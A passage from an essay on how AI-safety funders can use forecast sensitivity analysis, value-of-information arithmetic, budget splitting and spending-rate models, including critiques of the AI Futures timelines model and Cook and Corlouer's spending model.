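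Publishing dissent might have saved the Energy Department's project. Maize calls the five researchers credentialed and credible, but argues that Wright could have appointed their opponents too and released a report containing both views. Instead, more than 85 scientists wrote a separate rebuttal afterward. A funder choosing between two AI forecasts would learn more from one document in which each side answers the other.

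There is less evidence for separate funding. The National Academies' assessment carried weight partly because the Energy Department hadn't chosen its authors, but nobody can tell how much of that weight came from separate funding and how much from the Academies' reputation. A permanent review office isn't necessarily neutral either. During its review of the draft repeal, the White House's regulatory office added a 30-page appendix, which the EPA later dropped, on drivers' supposed preference for gasoline cars. Graham (2026) reports in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that a unit inside the EPA Administrator's office has replaced the agency's independent research office.

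AI safety funders could still try a version of the pooled funding that critics of the UN panel want. If they and the AI companies paid into a common fund, a national academy or similar body could choose the reviewers without knowing whose money paid for which review. One tenth of one percent of Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026 would cover fifty reviews at $20,000 each. The advisory-committee law wouldn't apply here, so a foundation could legally pick only reviewers who agreed with it, and outsiders wouldn't know unless it published the reviewers' names and estimates.

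## When does reporting sensitivity change how the money is spent?

Fifty reviews at $20,000 each would cost AI safety funders $1 million, and many of them would not change the grants. A review or sensitivity analysis is worth paying for only if it could change the funder's decision. Funders can often work this out beforehand with a few lines of arithmetic.

### An invented choice between two programs

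Suppose a funder has money for one of two programs. The fast one prepares emergency plans that use today's safety techniques, and the slow one builds a research community in a country that has few safety researchers. The invented figures below are units of value per dollar:

| Program | Powerful AI comes early | Powerful AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | 3 |

Real programs also differ in this way. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon, while building a safety community in China is more valuable if AI comes later, partly because it takes so long. The paper adds that work aimed at AI arriving early also trains people who can work on other problems if AI arrives late, which is why the fast program still yields 1 unit in the last column.

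Let p be the probability of early arrival. The fast program yields 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average. The slow one yields 3(1 − p), or 3 − 3p. They are equally good when 1 + 3p = 3 − 3p, so the break-even probability is one third.

At a forecast of 25%, the slow program comes out ahead, 2.25 to 1.75. If a funder must commit all the money today and accepts 25% as the average of the possibilities, the choice is the same whether that 25% is precise or uncertain, because both formulas are linear in p.

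The range matters when the funder can still gather more evidence, divide the money or question the forecaster's average. Suppose the plausible range is 10–50%. At 10% the slow program wins by 2.7 to 1.3, and at 50% the fast one wins by 2.5 to 1.5. The break-even point falls within the range, so more evidence could reverse the decision.

Describing the forecast as "unlikely" would hide this. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means 0–33%, which stops almost exactly at the break-even, so a reader would conclude that the slow program is the better choice whatever the true figure is. On the US intelligence scale it means 20–45%, which crosses the break-even, but a forecaster who was sure of 25% would use the same word.

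The yields are also guesses. If the fast program produced 8 units after an early arrival instead of 4, the break-even would fall to 20%, and the fast program would be the better choice at the same 25% forecast. A sensitivity analysis that varies only the arrival date would not show this.

### What would a review be worth?

Now suppose the funder can commission a review before choosing, and that it will either raise the estimate to 50% or lower it to 10%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results must average the current estimate of 25%, or the funder should already hold a different estimate. The chance of 50% is therefore 0.375 and the chance of 10% is 0.625.

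If the estimate rises, the funder switches to the fast program and expects 2.5 units per dollar. If it falls, the funder stays with the slow one and expects 2.7. Before the review, the expected value is

0.375 × 2.5 + 0.625 × 2.7 = 2.625,

compared with 2.25 without it. The review pays unless the delay destroys more than 1 − 2.25/2.625, or about 14%, of the value. The fee counts in the same way, so a $20,000 review that caused no delay would be worth buying for any grant above $140,000. In the earlier invented forecast, a month's delay in 2028 cost a project about 1.5% of its expected value. At that rate this review could take nine months and still break even.

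Delay probably harms the fast program most, and only if AI comes early. If that is the only harm, the review is worth doing as long as the delay leaves the fast program with more than 2 of its 4 units. At 2 units, the two programs tie even if the chance of early arrival is 50%, so the review can no longer help the funder choose between them.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers are right. If their revisions were pure noise, the true chance would stay at 25% and the funder would pick the worse program 37.5% of the time. The expected value would fall to about 2.06, which is lower than with no review at all. A funder who will act on the result should therefore think there is at least a one in three chance that the reviewers have found something real. (This treats a review as either fully informative or worthless, and most are somewhere in between.)

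A funder who knew for certain when AI would arrive would always pick the right program and expect 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25 units per dollar. That certainty would add 1 unit per dollar, the most any forecasting work could add in this example, and the review provides three eighths of it.

### When is a review worth nothing?

If the slow program yielded 6 units instead of 3 after a late arrival, the break-even would rise to 56%. The slow program would then be the better choice at every estimate between 10% and 50%. Reviewers could move the forecast anywhere in that range without changing the grant, so their work would not improve this decision, and any delay would only do harm.

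A review can also be worthless because the funder learns too little from it. Suppose the review in the original example could move the estimate only to 20% or 30%. The forecast would improve, but the slow program would be the better choice at either estimate.

Waiting for new data involves the same calculation. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year's data would narrow its forecast, it replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily grow. If timelines appear longer, the probability spreads over more years. A wider forecast can still help a funder. Data that widened the range but moved the estimate from 25% to 40% would be more useful than data that confirmed 25% exactly.

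Sensitivity analysis should come before review. It takes much less work, and a forecaster with a working model can produce a range of estimates in an afternoon. If the whole range is on one side of the break-even point, the funder can skip the review, at least for that grant.

### Splitting the budget

The funder could also give half the money to each program. In the original example, this yields 2 units per dollar whether AI arrives early (the average of 4 and 0) or late (the average of 1 and 3), so the return doesn't depend on the forecast. At a 25% chance of early arrival, the split yields 0.25 units per dollar less on average than the slow program. A cautious funder might accept that to avoid the risk of getting nothing if AI arrives early.

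An even split never has the highest expected value while each extra dollar is as useful as the last, except when the programs tie. Real programs run out of good people and projects. Suppose each program's yield grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money produces half the value. The best division is then:

| Chance of early arrival | Share for the fast program | Expected value |
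|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 3.00 |
| 25% | 38% | 2.85 |
| 50% | 74% | 2.92 |

Every change in the forecast now changes the grants a little, so there is no single break-even point to check. But review is worth less than before, because a funder who has already divided the money sensibly gains less from learning which program was better. The review that moves the forecast to 10% or 50% raises the expected value from 2.85 to 2.97, and a 4% loss from delay would cancel that gain.

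### How fast should funders spend?

Funders must also decide how much to spend now and how much to invest for later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of this choice. A single funder starts with $4 billion and each year buys "research", meaning the ability to make AI safe, and "influence" over the people who develop it. Unspent money grows. The model works in four steps:

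1. Spending adds to the stocks of research and influence, but with sharply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 1.23 times as much research.
2. Both stocks decay. Without new spending, half of the influence is gone in under three years.
3. Together the stocks determine how prepared the funder is, S. The probability that AI turns out well if it arrives then is 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))), an S-shaped curve. The constants l and S₀ describe how hard the safety problem is.
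4. A computer looks for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

The average share of capital to spend each year until 2030 came out roughly as follows:

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

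Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3% a year or less, so every cell supports spending faster. They give the bottom right cell as 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places.

The timeline forecast clearly affects the recommended rate, but its effect on the outcome varies between rows. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 39% in relative terms when the problem is of medium difficulty and the median is 2030. When the problem is hard and the median is 2050, it adds less than 2%, so a funder who believes this case doesn't need to settle the exact rate.

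The inputs are much rougher than the mathematics. There are about 40 of them, and Cook, who supplied the values, had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth used to estimate the $4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model appeared. Cook and Corlouer tested several assumptions one at a time:

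| Changed assumption | Effect on spending now |
|---|---|
| Future success counts for less | Faster |
| The funder's capital grows more slowly | Slower, but still above the actual rate |
| The funder starts with ten times as much | Much faster |
| Returns to spending diminish less | Faster |
| Existing research makes new research cheaper | Faster |
| Existing research makes new research more expensive | Faster |
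| Funders get a clear warning shortly before AI arrives | Faster |

The effect of wealth comes from the S-shaped curve. A rich funder can quickly spend enough to reach the steep middle, where each dollar has the most effect, while a poor one is better off saving until it can do the same. Nobody has measured the curve, so this advice depends on a shape the modelers chose. They were also surprised that the best spending rate was faster when research was more expensive, and they left the explanation for later.

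A month after publication, partly in response to a reader's comment, they varied nearly all the inputs together. Among schedules that spend the same share every year, those spending 4–6% did best. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best choice was about 8% before and 6% after. These results used few random samples and simpler schedules, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. They still support spending more than 3%, but they make the increase look much less urgent than the 12% in the middle cell does.

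*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a model with a different structure and finds an even lower best spending rate, never above 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. One likely reason is that the model counts money left over after AI arrives as valuable, which Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't. On $4 billion, the difference between 5% and 35% is $1.2 billion a year. The paper's author says the model isn't correct but might still be right "in the ways that matter".

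Cook and Corlouer consider the treatment of research funded by others to be their model's biggest weakness. If academics and AI companies would solve the problem anyway, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AI, which rules out much of what a campaign for regulation is meant to achieve. None of the 40 inputs properly represents either possibility.

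### Which assumptions move the AI Futures Model?

The spending models take as input a timeline forecast, which has inputs of its own. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model. Changing only the input that controls superexponential growth in task length can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

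The forecast also depends heavily on how long a doubling takes now and on the task length required for an Automated Coder. In the discussion below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), one of the modelers changed inputs one at a time. Making the doublings speed up by only 1% each time put the Automated Coder in January 2040. Keeping the original speedup but setting the present doubling time to 9.5 months put it in December 2039. Raising the required task length to its maximum didn't delay it that far. Two people who both forecast 2040 may therefore have very different assumptions, and different evidence would change their minds.

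Reporting sensitivity as a shift in the median is awkward for funders, because the median may not be enough to decide which program to fund. Suppose "early" means before 2032 in the two-program example. If the median is 2029, the chance of early arrival is above 50%, so the fast program is the better choice. If the median is 2034, the chance is below 50%, but it could be 40% or 20%, which are on opposite sides of the break-even point. Forecasters should report how each assumption changes the probability of arrival by a few fixed dates, so funders can use the date that matches their decision.

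### Why one input at a time is not enough

In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a median of 2029 for the Automated Coder. The median moved to 2034 when doublings were assumed to be steady instead of accelerating, and to 2030 when the present doubling time was also assumed to be about four months.

The faster doubling time therefore makes the Automated Coder arrive four years earlier when doublings are steady. It can't do this in the original version, because the arrival date would then be in 2025, which was almost over. The effect of one input depends on the value of the other, and a chart that changes one input at a time from a fixed starting point can't show this.

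In Cook and Corlouer's table, the effect of the safety problem's difficulty on recommended spending depends on when AI is expected to arrive. With a median arrival of 2030, a harder problem raises the recommended rate from 25% to 35% a year, but with a median of 2040 it lowers the rate from 18% to 8%. A funder who had seen only the 2030 results would therefore adjust for difficulty in the wrong direction if AI turned out to be further away.

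Unlikely values can also occur together. METR's note, by the researcher Thomas Kwa, presents a model with eight inputs, which gives a median of 2032 for AI automating 99% of AI research and development. Two inputs delay that date most:

- **Slow automation.** Kwa assumed that AI's efficiency must rise between about 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take automation from 50% of research tasks to 73%. The median passes 2036 only if the figure is above 37-fold.
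- **Research that gets harder.** Even near the pessimistic end of Kwa's range for how quickly software improvements become harder to find, the median moves only to 2034.

Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would need both. That is slightly too strong, because the first alone could push the date past 2036 at the top of its range. The chance of getting both depends on whether they are linked, as it did for the backup pumps in the reactor example. Kwa's simulations draw them independently, but both would be high if AI research is harder than it looks.

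Varying the inputs together, as Cook and Corlouer eventually did, accounts for interactions between them, though the modeler still has to decide which inputs are linked. Trying every combination isn't realistic, since testing three values for each of 33 inputs would require more than five quadrillion runs. Doing the same for the five inputs that the AI Futures Project considers most important would require 243 runs.

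No number of runs will find an error in the structure they all share, like those that critics found in the *AI 2027* timeline model. The replacement model's median inputs put a superhuman coder about five years later than the old model's had. The project attributes the delay to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
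| The model includes the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs | 1 year |

The first two rows, which account for three of the five years, are mostly changes to the model's structure. The old model had no input for experiment computing, so nobody could have varied it. Its builders also assumed, without noticing, that software would never become harder to improve.

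A second model can expose some of these assumptions. Kwa's model leaves out the task-length trend, the input that moved the AI Futures Model's date by 21 years, and its median still falls in the early 2030s, which is mildly reassuring about the trend. However, Kwa built it from the AI Futures Model and reused some of the same inputs, so the two models could agree and both be wrong.

Forecasters can also adjust the result by hand to allow for errors they haven't found. In August 2026 an AI Futures Project author lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, because he thought 70% was too confident. Eli Lifland has regularly moved the model's dates later for the same reason. These adjustments are guesses, but if forecasters publish the figures from before and after, funders can check whether the adjustment changes their decision. Both 70% and 60% are far above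 the break-even of one third, so the fast program would be the better choice either way. For a program with a break-even of 65%, the adjustment would change the decision.
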